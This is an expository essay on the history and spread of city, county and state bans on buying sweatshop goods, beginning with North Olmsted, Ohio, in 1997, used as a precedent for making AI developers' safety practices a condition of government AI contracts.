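# City bans on buying sweatshop goods as a precedent for safety conditions in government AI contracts

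## How governments set conditions on what they buy

Procurement is the process by which a government chooses suppliers and buys goods and services. Governments decide most purchases on price, quality and delivery. They can also attach social conditions, which are unrelated to whether the goods work, such as a requirement that no child sewed the police uniforms. In February 1997 North Olmsted, Ohio, became the first American city to ban purchases of goods from sweatshops, and other cities, counties, school districts and states followed. Governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related choice about whether to buy only from companies that take certain precautions when they build it. In both cases, the buyer cares how the product was made but cannot tell from the finished product. A blouse sewn by captives looks like any other blouse, and a chatbot whose maker skipped its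 safety tests answers a question about trash collection like any other chatbot.

### The steps of a public purchase

Governments usually buy ordinary goods through sealed bids. A purchasing office writes a specification of what it wants (for example, 400 police shirts of a certain cloth and cut) and publishes a notice inviting suppliers to name their price. Under the Hawaii State Procurement Office's *Competitive Sealed Bidding Procurement Method*, the notice must stay up for at least ten days. The contract then goes to the lowest "responsive, responsible bidder". A bid is responsive if it meets the terms of the invitation "without material deviation", according to the California Department of General Services' *Determining Responsive Bid and Responsible Bidder*. A bidder is responsible if it appears able to do the job. Under Ohio law, as reproduced by NASPO, the association of state procurement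 officials, officials weigh the bidder's experience, finances, facilities, management, record on earlier contracts and ability to carry out the work. In a flowchart from the UNC School of Government in North Carolina, officials find the lowest bid first and then check whether it passes these tests.

Nobody in this process asks what the sewing workers earn. In federal sealed bidding, under Part 14 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government chooses among qualifying bids using only price and price-related factors. A supplier that underpays its workers can therefore bid lower and win.

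A government can put a condition in the specification, so that a bid that ignores it is rejected as nonresponsive. It can add the condition to the criteria for a responsible bidder. Or it can put the condition in a contract clause, which binds only the winning bidder but still applies after the award. Courts limit how far a government can go with each method.

The contract also sets out the buyer's remedies if the supplier breaks the terms. The buyer might withhold payment, demand a repair, cancel, sue for damages or bar the supplier from future bidding, and it is in a much stronger position if the contract spells out these powers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities who oversee AI purchases. Three of them regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after harms had appeared,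 and cities seldom reopen a signed deal. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed it only five support calls.

Cities also buy without sealed bids. For complex things such as software, a city often issues a request for proposals and scores the answers on more than price. In one of the seven cities, ten employees marked each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the qualifications of the project team. Many purchases involve no competition. Below a certain dollar amount, an employee can pay with a city purchasing card and accept whatever terms the vendor offers. A city can also use a cooperative contract, which one public body negotiates and others may use on the same terms. Some of the cities had written new questions and clauses for AI, but Johnson and colleagues found that these often did not reach purchases made by card or cooperative contract. The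 same gap affects any condition that appears only in bidding documents, because it doesn't cover goods bought without bidding.

### Why garments became the target

No federal law defined a sweatshop in the 1980s, so the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had to choose its own definition when a congressman asked how widespread the problem was. GAO's *"Sweatshops" in the U.S.* (1988) defined a sweatshop as a business that regularly breaks both wage or child-labor laws and safety or health laws. GAO's *Garment Industry* (1994) used a looser test, counting any employer that violates more than one labor law on a list that ran from the minimum wage to industry registration. A broader definition, closer to what the cities had in mind, is a workplace that habitually breaks laws or agreed standards on pay, hours, safety, child labor or the right to organize,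 though each ordinance words it differently.

The term "sweatshop" comes from the tenement workshops of the 1880s and 1890s, where a middleman took an order at one price, paid workers less to sew it, and lived on the difference he "sweated" out of them. A century later, the garment industry still relied on subcontracting. According to GAO, fewer than 1,000 manufacturers divided the work among about 20,000 contractors and subcontractors. Opening a sewing shop cost little, so contractors undercut one another, and cheap imports pushed prices down further. GAO observed that manufacturers gained from low bids even when contractors achieved them by breaking wage laws. A city that awards its uniform contract to the lowest bidder can benefit in much the same way.

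Inspectors were scarce. The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division had 804 investigators for the whole economy in fiscal 1993, down from 970 four years earlier, and carried out an estimated 609 garment inspections. At that pace, it would have needed about 33 years to visit every contractor once. Nobody really knew how many of the shops were sweatshops. One expert guessed that 2,000 of the 6,000 shops in New York were, and an estimate for Miami was 400 of 500, but GAO did not verify either figure.

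Two scandals then brought the problem to the public's attention. Before dawn on August 2, 1995, federal and state officers raided an apartment complex in El Monte, a suburb of Los Angeles, and found 72 Thai garment workers whom a family of contractors was holding behind barbed wire and under armed guard. The workers sewed from seven in the morning until midnight or later for less than a dollar an hour, according to *Freeing Ourselves From Prison Sweatshops*, an account by their lawyer, Julie Su. Brand labels arrived in boxes, and the finished blouses went to department stores with those labels attached. The brands sent quality inspectors only to the operators' "front shops" in downtown Los Angeles, where other workers ironed and packed the clothes. Su argues that the inspectors knew, or should have known, that the orders could not have been sewn there, because the front shops had fewer than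 ten sewing machines in total. She was suing the companies, but the small number of machines makes her argument hard to dismiss. The companies at first denied any connection with El Monte and later settled for a total of more than $4 million.

The second scandal involved the television host Kathie Lee Gifford. On April 29, 1996, Charles Kernaghan of the National Labor Committee, a New York labor-rights group, told a panel of House Democrats that girls as young as 13 in Honduras were making her Wal-Mart clothing line, sometimes in 12-hour shifts. In the *Los Angeles Times* report *Human Rights Group Targets Disney, Kathie Lee Apparel Lines*, Gifford replied that she had been "totally unaware" of any problem at the plant, and Wal-Mart pointed to a strict vendor agreement that forbade child labor. The following month, federal investigators also found sweatshops making her line, according to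 the chronology in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Apparel Industry Partnership's Agreement* (1997). Gifford then joined the campaign.

A year to the day after the El Monte raid, Gifford joined President Bill Clinton and the heads of several clothing companies in the White House Rose Garden. In *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry*, Clinton (1996) named El Monte and the Gifford affair as the events that had awakened the public. He said the companies had agreed to make their products under decent conditions and to find ways to inform consumers that they were doing so. The companies formed the Apparel Industry Partnership with unions and consumer, religious and human rights groups, and it presented its code on April 14, 1997. The code bars employing children under 15 in most countries. It limits required work, outside "extraordinary business circumstances",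 to 48 hours a week plus 12 of overtime, and requires pay of at least the local minimum wage or the prevailing industry wage, whichever is higher. Some labor-rights groups objected that such a wage might not be enough to live on.

Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but those that did had to impose it on their contractors. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on the Apparel Industry Partnership*, was proud that the agreement was "industry-led and wholly voluntary". A purchasing ban, such as the one North Olmsted had passed two months earlier, instead requires suppliers to accept the city's terms if they want its money.

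### The four parts of a condition

Suppliers may accept terms without meeting them. To affect a factory, a condition needs a standard, a way to learn the facts, someone who checks, and a penalty. The partnership's monitoring principles contained a version of each: written standards, an information database, factory visits, and the correction of breaches.

Setting a standard is easier than getting suppliers to meet it. Wal-Mart's vendor agreement had one all along, and if Kernaghan was right, it did not keep children out of the Honduran plant. Kernaghan later testified at the U.S. House of Representatives' hearings on child labor (1996) that Wal-Mart had sent an unannounced inspector there on April 1 and that the inspector had confirmed his group's account.

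Facts about working conditions are hard to get because the company that signs the contract often does not make the goods. Gifford (1996), in *Testimony Before The U.S. House Subcommittee On International Organizations And Human Rights*, complained that much of the abuse happened among subcontractors, who were difficult to trace. Robert Reich, then secretary of labor, told the same subcommittee that when his investigators found a sweatshop, they traced its invoices to the manufacturers and retailers and then published the names. A city has no sweatshop investigators, so it has to get its facts from the supplier. It can require factory disclosure, which means the names and addresses of the factories that made the goods. Or it can accept supplier certification, a signed statement that the goods meet the standard, which is much easier but may give the city no information about working conditions.

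Someone then has to inspect the right building. El Monte's operators had regular visitors, so visits alone are not enough. Advance notice can also defeat an inspection. A labor-institute witness at the House hearings described a program in Bangladesh whose inspectors announced their visits, and said that three days' warning was enough for a factory to get rid of its child workers. The partnership's principles call for both announced and unannounced visits, and for confidential interviews with employees. It also matters who employs the inspector. GAO's *Defense Management* (2002), a study of how military stores could avoid goods made by child or forced labor, pointed to the industry practice of regular factory inspections by a company's own employees or contractors. An independent monitor, which the supplier does not choose, has less reason to ignore violations.

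Penalties can fail to hurt a factory's owner, or can harm its workers. Gifford planned to have her clothes made only in factories that would submit to surprise inspections, and to drop any that refused or ignored warnings. But she told the subcommittee that the Honduran factory still employed a steady 1,000 people after Wal-Mart had pulled her line, since other manufacturers did not seem to mind. Losing one buyer was not enough to hurt the owner. A withdrawal that does hurt can put the abused workers out of a job, which is why Kernaghan's group, having exposed the plant, was pressing Wal-Mart to go back and improve it. The partnership's principles have monitors work with a factory to correct what they find, an option closed to a buyer that can only cancel its contract.

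### What AI developers do about safety

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, as distinct from one that resells them or builds products on them. Developer safety practices are the testing, security, incident reporting and outside audits that such a company uses to find and limit dangers in its models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems before they release it. They guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. They also let some outside researchers probe their models for dangerous behavior.

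A purchasing officer can test a chatbot and count its wrong answers, but testing won't reveal how well the developer protects the model's weights or what it did after its last security breach. Johnson and colleagues heard of several vendors that gave cities even basic information about their systems only when asked, and of one team that bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk that it would give false information. The vendor also may not be the developer. In that case the city has no contract with the company whose conduct matters, just as a city that buys uniforms may have no contract with the shop that sews them.

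### Product conditions and company-wide conditions

A product condition is a contract term about the thing bought, while a company-wide condition covers how the supplier behaves in all its business, including work for other customers. Gifford's inspection plan was a product condition because it covered only clothes that carried her name. *Sweatshops*, a summer 1996 resolution by AFSCME, the public employees' union, includes both kinds in one sentence. It has AFSCME's local branches pledge to buy only from businesses that say no to sweatshops, a company-wide condition, and to refuse sweatshop products from businesses that sell them, a product condition.

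A city sets a product condition on AI when it requires a vendor to disclose what data the tool was trained on and how the vendor tested it. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied already ask for this information. A city would set a company-wide condition if it bought only from developers that safety-test every model they train, including models that no city uses.

A product condition is easier to check than a company-wide one, but a clothing supplier can also dodge it more easily, by filling the city's order from a clean factory and using a bad one for everyone else. An AI developer is less able to do this because it typically sells the same model to many customers, so a condition on how it trained or tested that model affects all of them. A product condition does not cover models that the developer has not released or runs only inside the company, so a city worried about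 those needs a company-wide condition.

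## North Olmsted, Ohio, 1997: the first ban

North Olmsted, a suburb of Cleveland, had about 35,000 residents in 1997. When the electric railway stopped serving it in 1931, the mayor replaced the trains with Ohio's first publicly owned bus line, according to Case Western Reserve University's *North Olmsted*. The sweatshop ban was also a mayor's idea. Ed Boyle, who is listed as mayor in the Cuyahoga County Planning Commission's *North Olmsted Master Plan* (1993), traced it to the news about Kathie Lee Gifford's clothing line. "The Gifford story really got my wife going," he said. He then realized that the city could easily be spending taxpayers' money on goods from similar factories.

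Boyle's argument was about complicity. He told the journalist John Nichols, in *City bans sweatshop products*, that government should not be "party to the exploitation of children and adults", whether they were children making soccer balls in Pakistan or women making Gap T-shirts in Guatemala. On this view, the ban only had to keep the city's money away from sweatshops, even if it improved none of them. Even a small buyer can do that if it can tell which factories are sweatshops.

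The council passed the ban in February 1997. Some accounts say May, but Nichols, who wrote about the ban that year, gives February. The council passed it as an emergency measure, "immediately necessary" for the health, safety and welfare of the people of North Olmsted. The phrase is a legal formula and did not mean that the city's shirts endangered residents. An Ohio council that declares an emergency can generally put a measure into force at once, without the usual 30-day wait.

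### What a supplier had to sign

Other communities were then considering selective purchasing laws, which stop a city from buying from companies that produce goods in countries with oppressive governments, such as Burma or China. Boyle's ban was based on working conditions instead of geography, so it applied to sweatshops in Los Angeles as well as Jakarta. It covered goods that the city bought, leased, rented or took on consignment (paying for them only once they sold). Some descriptions of the ban mention only clothing, but Nichols describes it as covering products in general, which fits Boyle's mention of soccer balls.

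Each vendor had to sign a statement that neither children nor forced laborers had made the goods. Forced labor included indentured and bonded labor, in which people work under a contract or debt they cannot escape. It also included prison labor, so the ban ruled out goods from American prison workshops.

The vendor then had to guarantee that the factory was safe, healthy, and free of physical, sexual and verbal harassment. The factory's managers had to let workers complain about conditions and form unions of their own choosing, and could not require anyone to work more than 48 hours a week. That limit was stricter than American law, which requires extra pay after 40 hours but sets no maximum for most adults. It was also stricter than the Apparel Industry Partnership's code, which let employers require overtime on top of the 48 hours.

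The city would cancel the contract if a vendor gave false information, refused to answer the city's questions or pleaded ignorance as Gifford had.

### How strict the rule was

Accounts of the ban disagree about whether it allowed exceptions. Nichols wrote that it "allows no exceptions", but according to a later summary, the city had to avoid sweatshop goods only "to the extent possible". Both may be accurate. The ban seems to have had no list of exempt countries or products, which is probably what Nichols meant. But the qualification "to the extent possible" would have let whoever was buying for the city decide when to make an exception, for example to buy firefighters' boots when no supplier would vouch that its boots were made outside sweatshops.

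The disagreement about wages is harder to resolve. According to Nichols, vendors had to guarantee pay and benefits enough to provide workers' families with food, shelter, clothing and medical care. In the later summary, the requirement was a "just wage", defined as the legal minimum in the country where the factory stood. Nichols wrote closer to the event and gave the terms in more detail, so his version is more likely to be correct.

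The two standards were far apart, even in the United States. At the federal minimum wage of early 1997, $4.75 an hour, a full-time worker earned $9,880 a year, while the government's poverty guideline for a family of three was $13,330. An American shirt factory could therefore have met the legal-minimum standard and still left its workers' families poor. But the legal minimum was much easier to apply, because a purchasing clerk could look it up. Applying a standard based on a family's needs requires somebody to work out those needs in each country that makes clothes, and Nichols mentions no formula for doing so.

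The amount of money involved is also in doubt. One published figure, $44 million a year on items from soccer balls to police uniforms, is not believable because it comes to more than $1,200 per resident. New York City, with about eight million people, was spending roughly $70 million a year on uniforms and other textiles a few years later, or less than $9 per resident. At that rate, North Olmsted would have spent about $315,000, and its other supplies would hardly have added another $43 million. The $44 million is more likely the city's whole budget, including salaries and road repairs. Losing North Olmsted's business might have affected a local uniform shop, but it would have been too small for any clothing brand to notice.

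### Buying police shirts under the ban

Suppose the police department wants 100 shirts, and a local uniform dealer offers the lowest price. The city's Board of Control has the power to award contracts, according to the City of North Olmsted's *Boards and Commissions*, and can approve the purchase once the dealer signs the statement. But the dealer orders the shirts from a distributor, which buys them from a brand, which hires a factory in, say, Honduras. The factory may have a smaller shop nearby make the collars.

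A dealer at the end of such a chain may know nothing about how the goods were sewn. Minneapolis school officials faced this problem with a similar policy, according to *Sweat-Free School Purchasing Resolutions*, an article from CorpWatch, a group that investigates corporate conduct. David Jennings, the district's chief operating officer, explained that the schools bought most of their sports equipment from local retailers, which worked through national distributors. The policy made those retailers responsible for the conditions in which their goods were made, but the manager of one local sports shop had no idea what those conditions were.

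The city could start with the shirt's label. American law requires a label to show the fiber, the country of origin and the name or registration number of a company that made, imported or sold the garment, but not the name of the factory. The country alone is occasionally enough to rule a shirt out. China, for example, allows no unions outside its official federation, so a dealer could not truthfully promise that workers in a Chinese factory were free to form unions of their choosing. The city could not judge a shirt by the words "Made in Honduras", because Honduras had both good and bad factories. "Made in USA" would not help much either, since the captives at El Monte were sewing in California.

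Next, the city could ask the dealer questions, which the dealer would have to pass up the supply chain. The brand might reply with its code of conduct, which, like Wal-Mart's vendor agreement, would not prove what went on in the factory. The brand might also decline to answer. The city could not compel it to, because the city's contract was with the dealer, but the city could still refuse the shirts.

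Even if the brand named the factory, the city would have nobody to send there. To check wages and hours, an inspector would have to compare payroll records with time cards, and both with what the workers said. To find out about harassment, or whether workers dared to complain, the inspector would have to interview them away from their supervisors. The city had a purchasing staff in Ohio, and the reported terms of the ban did not provide for an inspector or require factory disclosure.

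Because dealers could not plead ignorance, an honest dealer who wrote "I don't know" would lose the contract, while a careless one who signed without asking anybody would keep it unless someone later proved the statement false. If a newspaper exposed a factory in Honduras, the city could not tell whether its shirts came from there, because it did not have the address of the factory that made them. The ban therefore favored dealers who signed without checking, and the city could not distinguish them from dealers who had checked.

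The statement could still do some good, because a conscientious dealer with a city contract at stake might press the brand for an answer or switch to a brand that would give one.

By 2005, if not earlier, North Olmsted's police officers and firefighters were responsible for obtaining their own uniforms. If an officer bought a shirt at a store, the city would have had no vendor to sign its form and no contract to cancel.

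### Enforcement, and then neglect

Boyle's administration enforced the ban. Nichols observed that similar policies rarely went further than a proclamation, but that North Olmsted was "aggressively enforcing" its own. The clerk of council notified every business and resident in the city. Officials wrote to suppliers about the policy and asked about working conditions, and the city stopped buying goods if the supplier would not state that they were made in decent workplaces.

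The best evidence that the ban had any effect is an order of insignia patches for police uniforms. The city bought the patches through Shuttlers, a local clothing store, and became suspicious of conditions at the Indonesian factory that made them. The manufacturer refused to answer questions about wages and working conditions. "If we can't guarantee it, we're not going to buy it," Boyle said. To keep the city's business, Shuttlers moved the order to a unionized American company.

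The city never learned what the Indonesian factory was like. It acted on the refusal to answer, which was enough for Boyle's purpose because the city's money went elsewhere. The replacement was also easier to trust, because unionized workers can complain to someone who does not depend on their employer. But the ban was only a product condition. It did not stop Shuttlers from selling Indonesian patches to another suburb, and the workers in Indonesia gained nothing from the switch and may have lost an order.

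Boyle left office too soon to make this routine. *Home rule zoning passes*, a report by Sprawl-Busters, a campaign against big-box stores, shows that Norm Musial was mayor by May 1999. Ohio cities hold their regular elections in odd-numbered years, so the change probably came with the November 1997 election. If so, Boyle, the ban's author, was in office to support it for less than a year.

By early 2005, nobody at city hall was enforcing the ban. The clerk of council knew about it but not who was responsible for carrying it out. Donna Murphy, in the finance department, knew nothing about how the city applied it and was surprised that the clerk didn't either. Murphy's boss, Carrie Copfer, told Bjorn Claeson, an anti-sweatshop organizer who had helped develop a similar rule in Bangor, Maine, that the city was not implementing it. "The new administration simply didn't follow through," Copfer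 said. She also hinted that Boyle had wanted the ban because 1997 was an election year.

These are a few conversations retold at second hand, not an audit of the city's purchases, and Claeson was a campaigner with views about what makes such rules work. They are still fairly strong evidence about whether anyone was applying the ban in 2005, because the finance department would probably have known and its staff had no obvious reason to invent a failure by their own city. Copfer was not a short-term employee; the City of North Olmsted's *Roster of Officials* lists Copfer as director of finance years later. The remark about Boyle's motives deserves less weight, because a mayor can want votes and also mean what he says, and a purely symbolic measure would not have led to an argument over patches.

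The conversations also suggest that the ban lapsed because enforcement depended on a mayor who cared about it. After he left, no official was responsible for sending out the statements or reading the replies. Copfer did not describe a repeal or a court challenge. Murphy was interested in reviving some form of the effort, but eight years after the vote, that would have meant starting almost from scratch.

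It is unclear whether the ban is still in force. The city's administrative code (City of North Olmsted, *Part One*) has no chapter on sweatshops, and none of the chapters marked as repealed appears to concern them. If the code does contain the ban, it is most likely in Chapter 111, "City Contracts". But the ban may never have been added to the code. Nichols calls it an ordinance, while others describe it as a resolution, a form that councils often use for a city's internal business. The code, which the city certified as current to the end of 2023, includes only "general and permanent ordinances", so a resolution could remain in force without appearing there, and a new purchasing clerk who checked the code would not find it.

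## How the ban spread from Ohio to the mayors' association and beyond

Seven other cities around Cleveland adopted policies against buying sweatshop goods: Lakewood, Parma, Berea, Brook Park, Fairview Park, Bedford Heights and Elyria. *SweatFree Communities*, from the International Labor Rights Forum, lists all seven. The Forum, a Washington advocacy group, uses "sweatfree policy" for any public body's rule or resolution against buying goods made in sweatshops. The list gives no dates for the seven, so it is unclear how soon each one followed North Olmsted.

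The other Ohio cities probably got the idea from a neighbor rather than from a national campaign. Eight of the nine Ohio cities on the list, counting North Olmsted, are in greater Cleveland, and the ninth is Toledo. The list does not include Columbus, Cincinnati or Cleveland, the biggest buyers, where a national campaign would presumably have started. Suburban officials tend to know one another, and their cities can buy from the same suppliers. A uniform dealer that had already signed North Olmsted's statement would have had little reason to object to signing one for Lakewood.

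According to the Forum, none of the eight policies requires factory disclosure. Toledo's policy does, and so do those of Lucas County, which includes Toledo, and Cuyahoga County, which contains most of the Cleveland suburbs. North Olmsted's ban did not require factory addresses, so any suburb that copied it would not have required them either.

### Signs of a shared text

The wording of the bans is better evidence of copying than where they were adopted. North Olmsted's ban covered goods that the city purchased, leased, rented or took on consignment. Consignment is odd to include, because shops take goods on consignment to resell them, and cities resell very little. If another city's rule also mentions consignment, somebody probably copied the wording.

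In 1997 Pittsburgh passed Ordinance 32 to prevent the "purchase, lease, rental or taking on consignment" of goods made under sweatshop conditions, the same four transactions that North Olmsted listed, in the same order. The council quoted the ordinance's title in a later resolution, and the IWW, a labor union, reprinted that resolution in *story on sweatshop audit begins to spin in the City of Pittsburgh*. Brook Park's city code has a section headed "Purchase, lease, rental, etc., of goods produced under sweatshop conditions", with "etc." in place of consignment. This heading fits the pattern, though it is thin evidence about the rest of Brook Park's rule.

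Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, passed a similar ordinance in March 2007. The county was about to start buying roughly $10 million of goods a year for the city, and the Allegheny County Council wanted its sweatshop rules to match the city's so that joint purchasing would be easier to run. The county's standards are very close to those that Nichols reported from North Olmsted ten years earlier. Both limit required work to 48 hours a week, forbid physical, sexual and verbal harassment, and protect workers who complain or form unions of their own choosing. Both also count prison, indentured and bonded labor as forced labor, and require wages that cover food, shelter, clothing and medical care, listed in the same order.

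This last match also supports Nichols's account of North Olmsted's wage standard over the later summary, which described the standard as the legal minimum. The Allegheny ordinance requires a wage that meets workers' basic needs and, separately, all the benefits their country's law requires. If North Olmsted's text had the same two clauses, someone summarizing it could easily have combined them.

Some of the shared phrases were in common use. The Apparel Industry Partnership's code has the same three examples of forced labor, and its list of forbidden grounds for discrimination is almost identical to Allegheny County's. North Olmsted acted two months before the partnership presented its code, but the city and the partnership could both have borrowed from older company codes. That would not explain the consignment clause, so either Pittsburgh copied North Olmsted or both cities worked from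 someone else's draft.

As the ban spread, an important term about vendors' ignorance changed. North Olmsted would cancel the contract of a vendor that pleaded ignorance. Allegheny County instead has the vendor sign that it is "unaware of any circumstance or fact" pointing to a breach. Pittsburgh's contractors certify that "nothing has come to [their] attention", according to the newsletter of SweatFree Communities (2007), a national network of campaigners. A vendor that has never asked where its shirts come from can sign both statements truthfully. The change left vendors with no reason to find out, though the drafters may only have wanted to spare them from vouching for things they could not know.

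In 2000 Albuquerque, New Mexico, adopted the same terms in a policy on goods that the city bought, leased or rented. The policy included the 48-hour limit and listed the three kinds of harassment. It also called on the city to notify suppliers in writing and ask about working conditions, as North Olmsted's officials had done. It covered goods for resale by city-owned enterprises, which may be what the consignment clause was originally for.

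### The mayors' association

The U.S. Conference of Mayors, which represents cities of 30,000 people or more, reportedly also passed a resolution against buying sweatshop goods. The text has not been found, and its year and sponsor are uncertain. If Boyle sponsored it, it most likely passed at the association's annual meeting in San Francisco in June 1997. That meeting came four months after North Olmsted's vote and was probably the last one before Boyle left office.

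A resolution on sweatshops could not have bound any city, whatever its wording. Government Technology's *Mayors Meet in San Francisco* reports that the mayors at that meeting adopted a resolution, as a lobbying position, against federal legislation that would have stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on Internet transactions. A sweatshop resolution could likewise have recommended a policy to mayors, who would have had to persuade their own councils. It might have made the idea respectable, but there is no good evidence that any city acted because of it.

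### Unions, churches and schools

The spread is much better documented where an organization promoted the bans. The most important was UNITE, a union formed in 1995 when two garment and textile unions merged. UNITE drafted New York City's 2001 ordinance with the council's speaker, Peter Vallone, and one of its organizers in Milwaukee contributed to that city's 2003 ordinance. UNITE's procurement specialist, Dan Hennefeld, worked on policies in several other cities.

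Unlike Boyle, UNITE also wanted these rules to protect its members' jobs from competitors that paid less. Steven Weingarten, the union's director of industrial development, pointed out in The Nation's *No to Global Sweatshops* that New York had 80,000 apparel workers and said the city should at least stop rewarding irresponsible manufacturers. A sweatfree policy can help union members even if no foreign factory improves, as happened when North Olmsted's order for police patches moved from Indonesia to a unionized American company.

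Some suppliers had the same interest. When Portland, Oregon, considered a resolution in 2007, Roger Heldman of Blumenthal Uniforms testified for it. The company's police and fire uniforms came from union factories in Kentucky and North Carolina, so a strict rule would have hurt Blumenthal less than its competitors.

In 2006 AFSCME, the public employees' union, also resolved to support sweatfree laws for states, cities and school boards, noting that its members often wore uniforms made in sweatshops.

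At about the time of North Olmsted's ban, Archbishop Theodore McCarrick of the Catholic Archdiocese of Newark, New Jersey, added an anti-sweatshop clause to the archdiocese's contracts with vendors. The archdiocese began by checking the companies that supplied uniforms to its 60,000 students. It worked with New Jersey's labor department, a source of information that North Olmsted lacked, to identify distributors that dealt with local sweatshops. The region had about 300 unregistered garment factories. New Jersey later had one of the highest concentrations of governments on the Forum's list, with seven municipalities and eight counties. The archdiocese's example and the unions may both have helped, but the list cannot show which mattered more.

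Schools account for most of the policies. By early 2003, according to CorpWatch, 20 school districts in New York State had sweatfree purchasing policies, all less than a year and a half old. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who directed a coalition of unions and religious groups in the state, knew of no policy that had raised costs. More than 100 New York districts eventually adopted such policies. In Minneapolis, students campaigned for a resolution, and the school board added a clause committing the district to promote similar resolutions through the state's school boards association and a national group of big-city districts. Students in the suburbs and in Denver were soon asking the Minneapolis campaigners about doing the same.

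### From Bangor to Maine and Olympia

Some policies began separately from North Olmsted's. In Bangor, Maine, a Clean Clothes Campaign had started in 1996, the year before Boyle's ban. Maine had lost many garment jobs to Central America, and the campaigners wanted to persuade people that workers in both places were at the mercy of the same corporations. In June 1997 Bangor's council urged local shops to sell only clothes made under decent conditions. On October 25, 1999, it passed guidelines for the city's own purchases of clothing, footwear and textiles.

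Unlike North Olmsted's policy, Bangor's was not legally binding, but bidders had to disclose much more information. They filled in a "manufacturing facilities questionnaire" with the factories' names and addresses, and answered questions about wages, child labor, unions and independent monitoring. If a newspaper reported sweatshop conditions at a factory in Honduras, Bangor could look up whether the city had bought anything made there.

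Bjorn Claeson, the Bangor organizer who later telephoned North Olmsted's city hall, took the idea to the state government. Maine's legislature set up a 12-member commission on ethical purchasing and investment, which included Claeson and met four times in late 2000. Everyone who testified at its public hearing supported a code of conduct for suppliers. The Maine Legislature's *Final Report of the Commission to Study Economically and Socially Just Policies* (2001) includes Bangor's policy as an appendix. It recommends that every bidder sign an affidavit that its goods meet a state code, and that the purchasing director be able to request factory addresses and require an independent monitor's review. Maine passed a law in 2001, and was probably the first state to do so, since the commission had found none with such a policy.

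The commission also could not find out what these policies cost. The local ones were too new, and nobody had fully implemented or analyzed them, even though North Olmsted's ban was nearly four years old. Maine therefore relied on an argument and borrowed wording, without results from any earlier policy.

The Maine commission changed some of the ideas it borrowed. North Olmsted responded to a bad supplier mainly by no longer buying from it. The commission preferred suppliers that would use their influence to correct abuses at a factory rather than stop using it, and it wanted the purchasing director to be free to accept bids from companies that had found violations and were fixing them. This gives suppliers less reason to hide the violations they find.

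Campaigners in Olympia, Washington, used the policy of Bangor, Maine, as their guide and worked with Claeson on it. Their campaign took four and a half years and included five appearances before the city council's budget committee. The fire chief became an ally after the department's uniform vendor refused to tell the chief which factories made the uniforms. The council passed the resolution in March 2004, starting with T-shirts, sweatshirts and baseball caps. Like Bangor, Olympia required bidders to complete a "manufacturing facilities questionnaire".

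By then the campaigners had a national organization, SweatFree Communities. Groups from Maine, Minnesota, New York, Washington and Wisconsin founded it in 2003, six years after North Olmsted's vote, and Claeson became its executive director. The early policies had therefore spread without a central office to improve the text or track the results.

### Binding rules and factory addresses

An ordinance is a local law, which city staff must follow until the council repeals it. A resolution may give staff instructions, but it is often only a statement of opinion. Albuquerque used a third form, the memorial, which is a recommendation without the force of law. The table shows which form was used in some of the main cases. The last column, based on the Forum's list, marks the policies that require factory disclosure.

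| Place | Date | Form | Factory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Olmsted, Ohio | February 1997 | Ordinance or resolution (accounts differ) | No |
| Pittsburgh | 1997 | Ordinance | No |
| Bangor, Maine | October 1999 | Non-binding resolution | Yes |
| Albuquerque | 2000 | Memorial | No |
| State of Maine | 2001 | State law | Yes |
| Milwaukee | April 2003 | Ordinance | Yes |
| Olympia, Washington | March 2004 | Resolution | Yes |
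| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | March 2007 | Ordinance | No |
| Portland, Oregon | August 2007, October 2008 | Resolution, then a policy | Yes |

Binding rules were not always more informative than voluntary ones. Pittsburgh had an ordinance but no factory addresses, while Bangor asked for addresses under voluntary guidelines. Milwaukee's ordinance was both binding and informative, as is Berkeley's in California. The City of Berkeley's *Sweatshop-Free Procurement* has separate sections for suppliers' affidavits, verification, enforcement, exemptions and reports.

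Some places passed a resolution first and worked out the details afterwards. Portland took 14 months to turn its resolution into a policy, and Ashland, also in Oregon, took six. Such a resolution only promises rules, so it achieves little if the council loses interest before writing them. CorpWatch described the measures in Minneapolis and Los Angeles in early 2003 as an intention, "but not an actual policy".

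Of the 45 cities on the Forum's list, 24 require factory disclosure, as do most of the states. Only four of the school districts require it, and none of those is in New York. So the largest group of policies on the list comes from districts that do not require disclosure of the factories that make their gym clothes.

### What the counts include

About 30 American cities had sweatfree policies by early 2005. In March 2010, the Carnegie Council's *Public Procurement with a Conscience* counted 39 cities, 15 counties and eight states. The Forum, which absorbed SweatFree Communities in 2010, later counted 45 cities, 16 counties, seven states, 118 school districts, four dioceses and four high schools.

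The Forum gives the total as 195, but its categories add up to 194. The mistake is probably in the number of states, because the list itself includes eight. The list also includes 17 counties, not 16, so these figures are approximate. The apparent drop from eight states to seven does not mean that a state repealed its law.

Numbers like these were easy to reach because copying a policy took so little work. The *Model No Sweat Municipal resolution*, from the Maquila Solidarity Network, a Canadian labor-rights group, has a blank for the city's name. SweatFree Communities offered an outline of what a policy should contain. A council that adopted a rule like Pittsburgh's had to add one form to its bidding papers and have its suppliers sign it. Campaigning for a policy was harder, though neighboring councils could then use the text for free. In Portland, an organizer spent a year collecting some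 1,000 postcards and the support of 14 union locals and more than 30 churches and community groups.

The clothing industry did not resist much either. Hennefeld told CorpWatch in 2003 that there had been no vocal opposition so far. Nancy Young, a vice president at the athletic clothing maker Russell Corporation, was not worried about the new policies because "we aren't going to have to change anything". Young may have meant that Russell's factories already met the standards, since the company had its own guidelines and audits. But her lack of concern also suggests that Russell did not expect a school district to check.

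Enforcement was the expensive part of a ban, and a council could put it off until after the vote, when somebody had to read the affidavits or pay an inspector. Minneapolis school board member Judy Farmer noted that the district did not have the staff to make sure that its athletic equipment was not made in sweatshops, and the board cut the resolution down to what it considered feasible.

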